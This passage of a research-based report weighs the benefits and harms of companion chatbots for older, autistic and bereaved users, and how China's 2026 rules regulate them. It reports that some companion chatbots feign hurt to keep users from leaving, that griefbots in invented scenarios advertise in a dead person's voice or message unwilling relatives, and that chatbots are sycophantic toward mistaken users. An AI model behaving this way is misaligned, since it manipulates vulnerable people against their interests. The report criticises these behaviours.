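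The two experiments are still useful to anyone who can provide human contact. A charity with lonely clients and student volunteers should probably organize calls, whether or not the clients also have an ElliQ. A chatbot company usually can't provide callers. If it limits use, the user will spend the evening with whatever was already available, which for someone like Elicati may be a television.

### Controlled trials of companions for older people

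To estimate N − C, researchers need to compare older people who have a companion with similar people who don't, and ideally to measure the first group again after taking the companion away. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a registry entry for a trial of ElliQ, describes a design that does both. The researchers randomly assigned people aged 70 or over who lived alone to get the robot for eight weeks or to wait. The first group then returned it, and the researchers measured them again about nine weeks later, while the second group had the robot.

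The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The trial enrolled 54 of a planned 100 people. With 27 in each group, a simple comparison would have only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the phone calls, so a null result would be weak evidence of no effect. The trial also lent out robots for only eight weeks, and returning one then is easier than losing one after three years.

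Trials of other devices have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Social isolation, loneliness and depression improved more among those with the robot than in the control group. In a study of Hyodol, another robot for older people, loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but the reductions weren't statistically significant. The review also covers interviews in London and Osaka about a companion robot based on a language model. Participants saw some value in its company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation and the loss of human contact.

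These studies are small and test quite different products. Intuition Robotics also announced in January 2024, well after publishing its survey results, that it had added generative AI to ElliQ. Today's version may therefore be considerably better company than the one respondents rated, but it may also be more likely to keep someone home from social activities such as bingo.

Researchers in Texas are recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks and explain what does and doesn't fit into their day, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). The researchers should learn a lot about why people stop using the robot. The announcement mentions no comparison group, though, so the study probably won't show what users' lives would have been like without it.

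### When a device replaces visits

A care provider partly controls N, which has so far been treated as a fixed fact about a person's life. Lipham got her ElliQ through a volunteer who comes by to chat and check on her. If the volunteer's organization decided that she now had enough company and sent the volunteer elsewhere, ElliQ would be making up for visits she had lost partly because she had ElliQ.

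A study that started after the visits stopped could find that the robot helps, because by then the alternative would be an empty apartment. Lipham might still be worse off than when she had only the volunteer. Her minutes with ElliQ wouldn't reveal this, since she might talk to it just as much whether or not the visits continued. Someone would have to record visits and calls before and after the robot arrived to detect the harm.

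Researchers at the University of Melbourne, who interviewed older people about companion robots, also warn that programs like New York's need to watch for robots replacing human contact. At least on paper, New York's agency doesn't rely only on robots. It also funds online classes, a virtual senior center with live group programs, and rides for older people.

Companion robots are not obviously cheaper than human callers, though providers will be tempted to switch if they are. New York spends about $700,000 a year on roughly 900 robots, or about $60 per robot every four weeks. Participants in the phone trial were due about 17 ten-minute calls over four weeks, which is just under three hours of conversation. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, those calls would cost about $56. (The actual callers were volunteers who each received a $200 stipend.) Neither figure is complete, since callers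 need supervision and robots need technicians who make home visits. ElliQ is also available overnight, but on these figures a provider couldn't justify dropping human calls on cost alone.

### Consent and cognitive decline

New York tries not to give ElliQ to people with dementia. Caseworkers screen for it, and any caregivers have a say in whether the robot is a good match. Kahlon and colleagues also excluded people with cognitive impairments from the phone trial. The Baycrest trial, by contrast, accepted people who scored as low as 18 on a 30-point test of memory and thinking, where scores below 24 commonly suggest impairment. Its consent procedure included questions to check that participants understood the study, and it allowed for a substitute decision maker.

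Screening people at the start isn't enough, because they may keep a companion for years while their memory gets worse. Someone might agree at 78 to a device with a camera and a microphone that remembers every conversation, and by 82 no longer know that it does. Two New York legislators told the Times they were worried about what happens to such data.

A user may also forget that ElliQ is a machine. Dor Skuler, the head of Intuition Robotics, told WAMC that the robot regularly reminds people what it is. If someone tells it "I love you", it might reply that this makes its processor overheat. Skuler said that it is "not your friend". Yet Elicati remembers ElliQ telling her that they were friends now and asking whether it could call her Peanut. She obviously enjoys the joke and knows she is talking to a robot, but someone with dementia might take the words literally and believe a friend is in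 the room.

Older people may also be more susceptible to chatbots that act hurt when someone tries to leave. An audit found this tactic on five companion platforms. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that people who have lost relatives or pets have fewer others to care for and may transfer that care to a chatbot. A person with memory loss would be less able to recognize the tactic, and their heavy use would be weaker evidence that they want the company.

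The agency could repeat the consent conversation every year, with a caregiver present and without ElliQ asking the questions. But eventually some users won't be able to give a meaningful answer. A woman who greets ElliQ every morning but no longer understands what it is can't give informed consent to keeping or losing it. Her family and caseworker would have to decide whether she keeps it based on her behavior, such as whether she is calmer on days with the robot and whether she still looks up when her daughter comes in.

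## Autistic users and the goal of more offline socializing

Elicati would probably benefit from more human company if anyone could provide it. Some autistic people already have colleagues, relatives and invitations, and find much of that company exhausting. A target of more offline socializing measures the hours they spend with other people but not the effort those hours take.

Much of that effort goes into masking (also called camouflaging), which means hiding autistic traits around other people. An autistic person might copy colleagues' mannerisms, prepare scripts for small talk or fake eye contact. People mask to keep a job, make friends or avoid bullying. An autistic person may mask for a whole hour at an office party and not at all during an hour with a friend who doesn't mind silence, but both count as an hour of socializing.

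### Masking and distress

Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2018) surveyed 164 autistic adults and 169 adults from the general population for *Risk markers for suicidality in autistic adults*. On a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and behavior, 72% of the autistic group reached the cutoff that clinicians use for psychiatric patients, compared with about a third of the general population group.

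About 90% of the autistic adults had masked. The researchers scored masking by how often people did it, in how many kinds of setting and for how much of the day. People with higher scores also had higher suicidality scores, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, employment, living arrangements, depression, anxiety and other developmental conditions. Masking explained a further 3.5% of the variation in suicidality, which is modest but hard to dismiss given how serious the outcome is.

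This was also a one-time survey, though, so it may be that distress leads people to mask more. Van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflaging in autism*, followed 332 autistic adults for about two years and found no evidence that masking led to worse mental health. People who masked more had more difficulties at the start, but these eased slightly over time. Based on the study's coefficients, someone whose masking score was one standard deviation above average improved by about 5 points on a scale from 90 to 450, while someone one standard deviation below average got worse by about 2.

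Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who start with unusually bad scores tend to improve anyway. The second survey also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when participants probably had fewer social situations to mask in, although their average masking score barely changed. Masking and distress are clearly correlated, but it is unsettled whether one causes the other.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

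In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and called this the double empathy problem. An autistic employee may miss a colleague's hint, and the colleague may mistake a direct answer for rudeness. Researchers had long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a deficit in the autistic person, but there is good evidence that non-autistic people misunderstand autistic people too. They have trouble reading autistic people's facial expressions, and they quickly form negative impressions that make them less willing to talk to autistic people.

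In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea with a version of the game of telephone, in which one person heard a story and told it to the next, who passed it on. Chains of autistic people preserved as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while chains that alternated between the two lost more. Participants also reported better rapport with people from their own group. But the experiment was small. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, a later analysis of the same sessions, reports 72 participants, nine of them in final positions, which means there were three chains of each type.

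A larger study did not replicate the main result. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people at three universities, and mixed chains did no worse than autistic or non-autistic ones. Autistic chains again did about as well as non-autistic ones, though they lost details of a fictional story somewhat faster. Rapport was highest among non-autistic people, and ratings in autistic and mixed chains differed by less than three points out of 500. So it would be premature to replace the goal "see more people" with "see more autistic people", even though many autistic people say they are more comfortable in autistic company.

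Crompton and colleagues suggest that masking could explain why the mixed chains did so well. Someone who works hard to fit in may communicate smoothly and be well liked, but the effort may harm their mental health later. They didn't measure masking, so this is a guess. If it's right, even a conversation that both people rate highly could leave one of them worse off.

### How contact can rise while wellbeing falls

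Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autistic woman's wellbeing for the week rises by 0.5 points for each hour she spends with people without masking, and falls by 0.2 for each hour she spends masking. She spends four hours a week with a close friend, without masking, which adds 2.0 points.

A chatbot then encourages her to get out more, and she starts going to work social events for seven hours a week. She masks throughout, and she is so tired that she sees her friend for only three hours. Her weekly contact has risen from four hours to ten, but company now adds only

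0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 0.1 points

A company that tracked offline socializing would record this as a great success. It might be right if one of her colleagues became a friend with whom she could stop masking, since she might have to spend hours masking before that could happen. But the company couldn't tell from the number of hours whether such a friendship was forming.

The chatbot's reasons for recommending people may also not apply to this woman. OpenAI's model answer to a user who prefers AI mentions that real people offer surprise, which may be what she finds tiring.

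### What autistic and ADHD users do with chatbots

Part of a chatbot's appeal to autistic users is that they don't have to mask when talking to it. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism from 2023 to 2025. One person liked that ChatGPT "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Another, overwhelmed at a public pool, typed a few words and got help immediately. People also used ChatGPT to start tasks they were stuck on, soften blunt emails and work out what vague messages meant.

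Several of these uses support human contact. The person at the pool was already among people, and the emails were to colleagues. Someone else worked through difficult emotions with ChatGPT to avoid overburdening the people they loved. This might have replaced a conversation with one of them, but it might also have made the relationship easier to maintain.

People with ADHD report similar uses. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 61 Reddit communities by Carik and colleagues, which found that neurodivergent people, including those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, were using language models for productivity, communication and managing emotions. Many found the default answers poorly suited to them and wrote their own instructions to fix this.

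There is also some experimental evidence on ADHD. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomized trials, describes a chatbot that improved adults' ability to regulate their emotions by delivering cognitive behavioral therapy and information about ADHD. In another trial, a chatbot that read stories with children with ADHD did as well as professional social workers. Each chatbot was built for a specific task, so we can infer little from these results about someone with ADHD who chats with ChatGPT late into the night.

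An experiment with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, shows why autistic people might prefer a chatbot's advice to a person's. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) asked 11 autistic workers to discuss their own problems at work with GPT-4 and with a person posing as a chatbot. Nine preferred GPT-4. They liked its clearly structured answers, its speed and its privacy. The person often asked questions before giving advice, which seven participants found off-putting, although an adviser needs to ask such questions to learn what would suit a particular person.

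A counselor who runs job training for autistic students reviewed GPT-4's answers. Many resembled the advice she would give, but she worried about what would happen when people followed them. GPT-4 told one participant to be approachable without explaining what that involves. It tended to assume that difficult conversations would go well, so someone asking for accommodations could be unprepared for a refusal. It also told a veterinarian's assistant to always put the patient's wellbeing and satisfaction first, which could lead to overwork.

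Some of GPT-4's suggestions, such as keeping eye contact and smiling, amounted to masking. Only two participants told it they were autistic, and it still gave them such advice afterwards, though less often. The study used only one counselor, and Jang and colleagues note that her profession also tends to encourage some conformity. The experiment measured which adviser participants preferred and did not test whether the advice worked in the office.

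### Practicing conversation with Noora

Noora, a chatbot from Stanford University, is designed to make human contact easier rather than to provide company. It presents a statement, such as a complaint about a stressful job, and asks the user to judge whether it is positive, neutral or negative and then reply with empathy. It praises a supportive reply and suggests a better one if the user's reply is not supportive. Lynn Koegel, who leads the research, says that Noora is not meant to replace a friend.

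Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, describes a randomized trial with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Half were asked to do ten exercises a day with the chatbot, Noora, five days a week for four weeks, while the other half waited. Each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a person before and after the four weeks. The share of empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and barely changed in the waiting group. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) gives the average increase as 38%, but those figures show a rise of 34 percentage points, or a tripling. In a second study, three autistic interns at a hospital also gave more empathetic replies to their job coaches after using Noora.

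It is impressive that the skill carried over to conversations with people, but more empathetic replies don't necessarily mean a better social life. Some participants may have cared all along and learned how to show it, and they would get the same score as any who learned to give the replies other people expect, which is close to masking.

*Noora*, a post on the blog Autism Answers Back, objects that the Noora chatbot asks only autistic people to change. This criticism is reasonable if autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, though Noora's users had asked for help. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a tool that instead uses a language model to teach non-autistic people how autistic people communicate. The two approaches are compatible, but an autistic person who has to get through a shift tomorrow can only start with the kind of help Noora offers.

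### When a model knows the user is neurodivergent

If a chatbot's default advice encourages masking, an obvious remedy is to tell it that the user is autistic. Gupta and Buryi tested this with two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 24 questions about planning, technical topics, distress and how to seem more "normal". They combined these with four user profiles (autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD) under three conditions:

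- the model received no information about the user
- the model received the profile, which also listed traits and communication preferences
- the model received the profile and four instructions, one of which told it not to advise masking

This produced 2 × 4 × 24 × 3 = 576 answers. Two language models then scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much it encouraged masking.

| Average masking score | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
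|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Profile only | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Profile and instructions | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The profile alone made almost no difference, even though it contained more than a diagnosis. The instructions reduced the scores by 36% for GPT-5 and 44% for Claude. Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and Buryi give the last row as 0.40 and 0.29, which would make both reductions nearly 50%.

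The averages are low on a four-point scale, but most of the questions gave a model little reason to mention masking. If a quarter of the questions were about seeming normal and only the answers to those scored above zero, GPT-5 would have averaged 3.12 on that quarter when it had no information about the user.

The two judges agreed well on masking. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.835 in the paper's text and 0.808 in its results table. Both figures are above the 0.67 the researchers required. The judges agreed too little on four other possible harms, including stereotyping and treating users like children, for the test to show whether those changed. The judges were also the same class of models as the ones they judged, so they might share their blind spots. No neurodivergent people rated the answers.

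A lower masking score also may not always be better for the user. In one question, someone whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" in meetings asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without information about the user, both models gave practical tips for doing so. With the instructions, they rejected the goal and offered ways to decode what the boss meant. The second answer may be healthier in the long run, but someone about to lose their job might need the tips. Training a model to minimize this score could make it refuse to help people mask when they have good reason to.

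### When chatbot use narrows a life

Many autistic users want more company than they have, so chatbots shouldn't ignore their social lives. *Evaluating measures to assess loneliness in autistic adults* (Grace, Remington and colleagues, 2023) reports that 66% of the 203 autistic adults surveyed said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 21% of the general population. The two groups weren't matched, and lonely people may have been more willing to answer, but the gap is very large.

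A chatbot can also add to masking. One person in Ma and colleagues' data started using ChatGPT to improve messages and eventually couldn't send an email without it. Their contact with colleagues may have gone more smoothly than ever, but they felt that algorithms were interacting with people through them, and called this the "ultimate masking".

Ma and colleagues also warn that a chatbot's tendency to agree is riskier for people who take its statements literally. They say it can reinforce delusions, but their evidence for this is weak, because the posts they quote are mainly warnings to others about self-diagnosis. A more worrying example, which they list as a benefit, is a person who had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria for autism and came away with no doubt that they were autistic. They may well be right, but a chatbot that tends to agree would be bad at telling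 them if they weren't. The instructions in Gupta and Buryi's test sharpened this tension because they also made the models more validating, which is welcome when someone is upset but risky when they are mistaken.

Avoidance is harder to notice because it brings relief. Someone who dreads a family lunch might stay home with a chatbot and feel better at once, which makes the next lunch easier to skip. After a year, they may have drifted away from the one cousin they never had to mask with. In the survey of vocational students described earlier, support from a chatbot predicted more social anxiety later, which is consistent with this pattern, although the survey wasn't about autistic people.

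Nobody seems to have measured how common these problems are. Ma and colleagues sorted the benefits in the posts they studied into 239 codes and the risks into 50, but these numbers count themes rather than people. Someone whose life has narrowed may also have little reason to post about it.

### What loneliness scales measure in autistic people

A person who avoids group lunches out of fear and a person who is happy alone can spend the same number of hours with other people. To tell them apart, a company would need a measure of loneliness that works for both. Most research on loneliness in autistic adults uses questionnaires written for the general population. *Loneliness in autistic adults*, a systematic review, found eight such questionnaires in use, four of them versions of the UCLA scale.

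Grace and colleagues asked their participants to complete the 20-question UCLA scale and a longer one, and to say directly how often they felt lonely. Scores on both scales were moderately correlated with the direct answers (about 0.5 in size), which the researchers take as a sign that the scales work reasonably well. But the UCLA scale's correlation of 0.53 means that it shares only about 28% of its variation with the direct answers. Some of the rest is surely noise, since the direct question has just five possible answers.

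Participants' comments suggest that some of the UCLA loneliness scale's error with autistic people is systematic. The scale asks how often people feel isolated from others, and one participant answered "often" but regarded avoiding people as a success. Others said that having little in common with the people around them was part of being autistic. Some had close friends online or felt less lonely because of their pets, and didn't know how to count them when answering. Masking also made answers hard to interpret, because a person can truthfully report seeming outgoing while hating it.

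These problems probably don't account for the high rates of loneliness. The autistic participants averaged 60 on the UCLA scale, against 39 for the general population. Each question is scored from one to four, so seven of the 20 would have to be off by the full three points to produce the whole gap. The direct question, which doesn't mention being alone or being different, also showed a large gap.

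The flaws matter more when a company wants to measure change. Seeing more people can by itself improve the score, as it can with the wellbeing questions in the Character.AI survey. An autistic user who starts going out three evenings a week will probably report feeling alone less often, even if they weren't lonely before and are now exhausted.

To show that a loneliness scale means the same thing in two groups, researchers have to check that equally lonely people in both give similar answers. Grace and colleagues had no non-autistic participants, so they couldn't do this. According to *Quality-of-life measurement in randomised controlled trials of mental health interventions*, no studies appear to have validated the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a widely used broader measure of wellbeing, with autistic adults. But researchers have validated the World Health Organization's short quality-of-life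 questionnaire with them, and worked with autistic people to write nine extra questions for it.

Grace and colleagues suggest similar changes to the UCLA scale, such as telling people to include online friends and pets, and asking how often they feel lonely instead of how often they feel alone. Until someone tests a revised version, the direct question may be the better choice for a chatbot company, because a user who spends every evening alone and enjoys it can answer "never".

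## Bereaved users and chatbots that imitate the dead

The right target for a bereaved user can change within months of the death, whereas a target that suits an autistic user may suit them for years, because autism is lifelong. Two hours a night with a chatbot may help a widow get through the first few weeks. A year later, the same two hours may be keeping her from seeing other people.

### Grieving in two directions

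The psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed the dual process model as an alternative to older theories, which treated grief as a series of stages that ends when the mourner lets go. They originally developed it for people who had lost a husband or wife. In the model, loss-oriented coping deals with the death itself, through crying, longing and remembering. Restoration-oriented coping deals with life afterwards, and includes learning to do the taxes a husband always did, meeting new people and taking a break from grief. *Development and evaluation of the Good Grief program for young people* explains that, according to the model, people adjust best by moving back and forth between the two. Stroebe and Schut call this oscillation, and in passages quoted in *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night*, they say it includes avoiding the loss at times.

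A target of less chatbot use or more socializing rewards only restoration. If the model is right, a mourner who spends one evening crying over old letters and the next at a friend's house is coping well on both days. The worrying case is a mourner who can do only one of these things.

Many researchers have also given up the idea that mourners need to detach from the dead. *Growing around grief* describes continuing bonds theory, in which healthy grieving can include maintaining a relationship with the dead through memories, rituals or objects. So a man who tells his late wife's photograph about his day isn't necessarily grieving in an unhealthy way, although a chatbot that imitates her differs from the photograph because it answers him.

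### When grief becomes a disorder

The two main diagnostic manuals now include prolonged grief disorder, which involves persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, along with other symptoms that seriously impair daily life. *When the body speaks of loss* notes that the World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires at least six months of this, while the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR requires at least twelve. Someone in the eleventh month could therefore have the disorder under ICD-11 but not under DSM-5-TR. The ICD-11 criteria, reprinted in *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025), also cover people who keep functioning only through significant extra effort.

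Estimates of how many mourners develop prolonged grief disorder vary widely. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, puts it at 3–4% of bereaved adults in representative samples. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*, put it at about a quarter of people bereaved during the pandemic. Eisma objects that at least 10 of their 13 studies used volunteers, and an earlier review found that such samples give rates about three times as high as random ones (16% against 5%). Six of the 13 also used questionnaires that don't match the current criteria. The lower figure is probably closer for mourners in general, but the disorder is much more common after some losses. Among bereaved parents, the median estimate in Nafarieh and colleagues' review was 29%.

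Most people also recover. In one study in that review, 7.3% of bereaved caregivers had the disorder six months after the death and 1.9% had it after three years. Unless the worst affected dropped out of the study, about three-quarters of those who had the disorder at six months no longer had it by three years. Many mourners, like ElliQ's users, would therefore feel better after a while with or without a chatbot.

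### Ten mourners and their chatbots

Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed ten mourners recruited through social media and online forums. Nine were men. Five of the ten had a chatbot imitate the person who had died, who was a father in three cases, a fiancée in one and a half-sister in one. Three of them used Project December, a service built on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, one used Replika, and one, a software engineer, trained his own. The other five mourners used Replika as a friend or romantic partner.

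The participants knew that they were talking to software, and many of them turned to it when nobody else was available. The one woman in the study talked to an imitation of her father late at night, partly because she worried about wearing out her friends and family with the same subject. She still found it more effective to talk to friends and family than to the chatbot. Another participant, who had never been close to his father, used an imitation of him to have a conversation they had never had, and found it cathartic.

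The researchers had worried that mourners would withdraw from other people, but many participants said the chatbot complemented their social lives. In the clearest case, compensation seems to have led to more human contact. A widower who had been close to suicide took Replika as a virtual girlfriend and said it saved his life. With its encouragement, he started visiting his parents for coffee, then went back to restaurants. He also made new friends.

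Another man had begun skipping the Friday board game nights he used to attend every week. He had found it harder to be around people since his stepfather died, but a company that tracked socializing might have blamed his Replika.

These accounts are encouraging, but the researchers recruited people who already used chatbots, so they found nobody who had failed to connect with one. They also suspect that some participants emphasized their human relationships for fear of being judged. Most use also seems to have been light. The paper lists hours for seven participants but doesn't specify whether these are totals. If they are, none of the seven spent more than 20 hours with the chatbot, which someone chatting two hours a day would reach in ten days.

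### Larger studies, still without a control group

Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to an imitation of a dead relative, friend or other person for one month to two years, nine of them for at least a year. Most reported relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the imitation felt like forgiveness.

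The imitations also affected what people remembered. One woman showed her AI grandmother an old photo, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the chatbot had made it up. Another woman gradually forgot her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. People idealize the dead without chatbots too, but chatbots can also invent new events, which photographs can't do.

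Users often noticed the risk of dependence themselves, especially when the chatbot got a memory wrong and broke the illusion. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, which should make them more comforting but would also remove an accidental reminder of that risk.

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, had 16 bereaved people try two imitations of the person they had lost, for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person, while the other spoke about them in the third person. GPT-4 generated the answers and a researcher relayed them. Participants preferred the first-person version for its immediacy but feared relying on it too much. Some found the third-person version's distance steadying, while others ignored the difference and talked to it as if it were the dead person. A single session can't show the effects of using such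 an imitation for a year. Westword reports that the researchers have begun further studies.

None of these studies compares mourners who use a chatbot with similar mourners who don't, and there seems to be no controlled trial of chatbots that imitate the dead. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 articles and reports reductions in grief and depression, but it also covers online therapy and support groups, so the reductions may have little to do with chatbots.

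### Talking about the dead and talking to them

ElliQ keeps Dorothy Elicati company without pretending to be her late husband. ChatGPT can also keep a widow company this way when she opens it at three in the morning. She might talk about her husband for an hour and then ask how to cancel his phone contract, so the same chatbot can help with both loss and restoration. If she would otherwise be lying awake, the conversation doesn't replace human contact, though it may keep her up longer.

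A chatbot that imitates a widow's dead husband mostly serves the side of grieving that focuses on the loss. It can also take up time she would have spent with people who knew him. If she asks the imitation about their honeymoon instead of phoning his brother, she loses a conversation with someone who is also grieving. She could also lose the imitation, as users in China did when services suspended imitations of the dead in 2026.

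Bereaved people seem to distinguish between AI that helps them with grief and AI that imitates the dead. Empathy's *Grief in the Age of AI* surveyed 6,002 bereaved adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. Of these, 56% were comfortable with AI giving them information about grief and advice on coping, but most rejected or felt uneasy about AI copies of the dead. Empathy, which sells grief support, also found that 97% of those who used AI in grief reported at least one positive impact, but help with a single form could count.

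A regulator couldn't separate the two uses by product. Of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees, 20 had built their imitation with a general assistant such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, so rules for specialized "griefbot" companies would not have covered most of them. The assistant has a better chance of distinguishing the two uses, because users usually have to describe the person they want it to imitate.

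Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, use three invented services to explore what could go wrong. In the first, a grandchild creates an imitation of a grandmother who never agreed to it. Once a free premium trial ends, the imitation starts recommending a food delivery service in her voice. In the second, a dying mother leaves an imitation for her young son, and it begins to suggest that they will soon meet in person. In the third, a parent secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to an imitation of themselves. After the parent dies, one adult child wants nothing to do with it but gets a stream of messages from the imitation anyway. Another uses it, becomes exhausted and can't end the service because of the contract.

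These scenarios don't show how often such things happen, but the commercial pressure is plausible, because a company that charges by the month earns more from a customer who never finishes grieving. In an interview with Coda Story, the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler raise similar worries about deliberately addictive design and advertising aimed at mourners.

A target for reducing use would address some of this harm, but not the unwanted messages. A child who never opens the chatbot would fully meet the target, yet could still receive weekly messages from a chatbot imitating a dead parent. Preventing that requires a rule about who has agreed to be contacted and how they can stop the messages.

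### The same two hours in the second week and the eleventh month

Suppose a woman's husband dies, and she talks to a general chatbot for two hours every evening for the next year. In the second week, the alternative is sitting in a silent house. With invented numbers, an hour of chatting is worth 0.4 points of wellbeing to her and an hour of silence 0.1, so the effect of an hour's use is

b = 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3

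By the eleventh month, her choir has asked her back. An hour with the chatbot is now worth 0.2 points, and an hour at choir would be worth 0.6:

b = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

If b fell steadily in between, it would cross zero a little under five months after the death. A study that measured her only then would find that the chatbot made no difference.

She might also have rebuilt her life by the eleventh month, going to choir, seeing her sister on Sundays and chatting with the bot on evenings when she has no other plans. Her two hours would look the same in the usage data. The table shows the result under each of three rules.

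| Rule | Second week | Eleventh month, life rebuilt | Eleventh month, life narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of one hour a day | Too much | Too much | Too much |
| Limit of three hours a day, falling by 15 minutes each month | Fine | Too much | Too much |
| Monthly check on daily functioning | Struggling, as expected | Fine | Needs attention |

The fixed limit gives the same result in all three situations because her use is the same in each. Raising the limit to three hours would only change that result to "fine".

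The falling limit is appropriate in the second week. By the eleventh month, it allows her 30 minutes a day, which may be a useful push if she has stopped going out but restricts her unnecessarily if she hasn't. If people who still chat for two hours a day were like mourners in general, only about 3 or 4 in every 100 people the limit stopped would have prolonged grief disorder. The real share is probably higher, since people who are stuck in their grief may chat more, but nobody has measured it.

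This limit also reaches zero on the first anniversary of the death, when she may want to talk about him more than she has in months. It would suit grief that fades on schedule, but according to the dual process model, people keep returning to the loss. The company would also need to know when the death happened. A participant in Xygkou and colleagues' study talked to an imitation of his fiancée eight years after she died, when a limit counted from her death would have allowed him no time.

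A functioning check covers whether she is sleeping, eating, paying her bills and seeing anyone. It is the only one of the three rules that distinguishes the two versions of the eleventh month, but it also depends on timing. Almost anyone would do badly on it two weeks after losing a husband, and a company that cut her off for that would be punishing her for grieving. Early answers are more useful as a baseline, although signs that she might harm herself need a response at any time.

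The chatbot may not have caused a bad result in the eleventh month. The user may have prolonged grief disorder and be talking to the chatbot because she can't face the choir. Taking away her two hours with the chatbot wouldn't treat the disorder, so the chatbot should first encourage her to see a doctor or grief counselor. It could also ask what she does on the evenings when she doesn't log on, which might show whether it is replacing other activities.

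## China's 2026 rules on companion chatbots

In the summer of 2026, three large Chinese chatbot apps (ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao) removed the feature that let users create their own characters, just as new national rules on companion chatbots took effect. Some Chinese mourners lost characters that imitated the dead, and nobody first checked how they were coping. The rules are considerably more lenient towards adults than the removals suggest.

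### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, effective July 15. The law firm City-Yuwa Partners translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. A general assistant could therefore fall under the rules when it plays a widow's late husband every night, but not when it only answers her tax questions.

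Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence. Because the article concerns goals, a companion chatbot that displaces human contact unintentionally doesn't obviously break it.

Article 8 comes closer to regulating effects. In the Japanese translation, it bars providers from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. On that reading, the ban would not cover someone with no relationships to damage, much as OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance does not. But Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes the clause as covering services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", which would include dependence that harms no relationship.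 A cautious company would presumably prepare for the broader reading.

When a provider sees signs of excessive dependence, Article 18 requires it to display a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, saying that AI generated the conversation. This is an odd remedy because it corrects a false belief, and the mourners in Xygkou and colleagues' study knew they were talking to software and used it anyway. The notice would be more useful to someone with dementia who thinks a friend is in the room, if they understand it.

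The Measures require a provider that notices extreme emotions in a user to respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life is at risk or they face a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published for comment in December would have required providers to assess each user's emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene if they found addiction. The final text requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, but does not explicitly require them to assess every user for it.

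### Who gets the two-hour reminder

Summaries of the Measures differ on when the reminder is required. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties that apply when a user shows signs of dependence. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) describes it without that condition.

The full text supports the newspaper. One sentence of Article 18 requires the AI notice for users who show signs of dependence. The next sentence requires a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and it has no such condition, so it applies to all users. The December draft put these duties in separate articles, and the final version merged them into one paragraph, which may explain the confusion.

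The rule on long sessions also became milder. The draft would have required providers to tell users to pause after two hours, but the final text only requires them to tell users how long they have been chatting.

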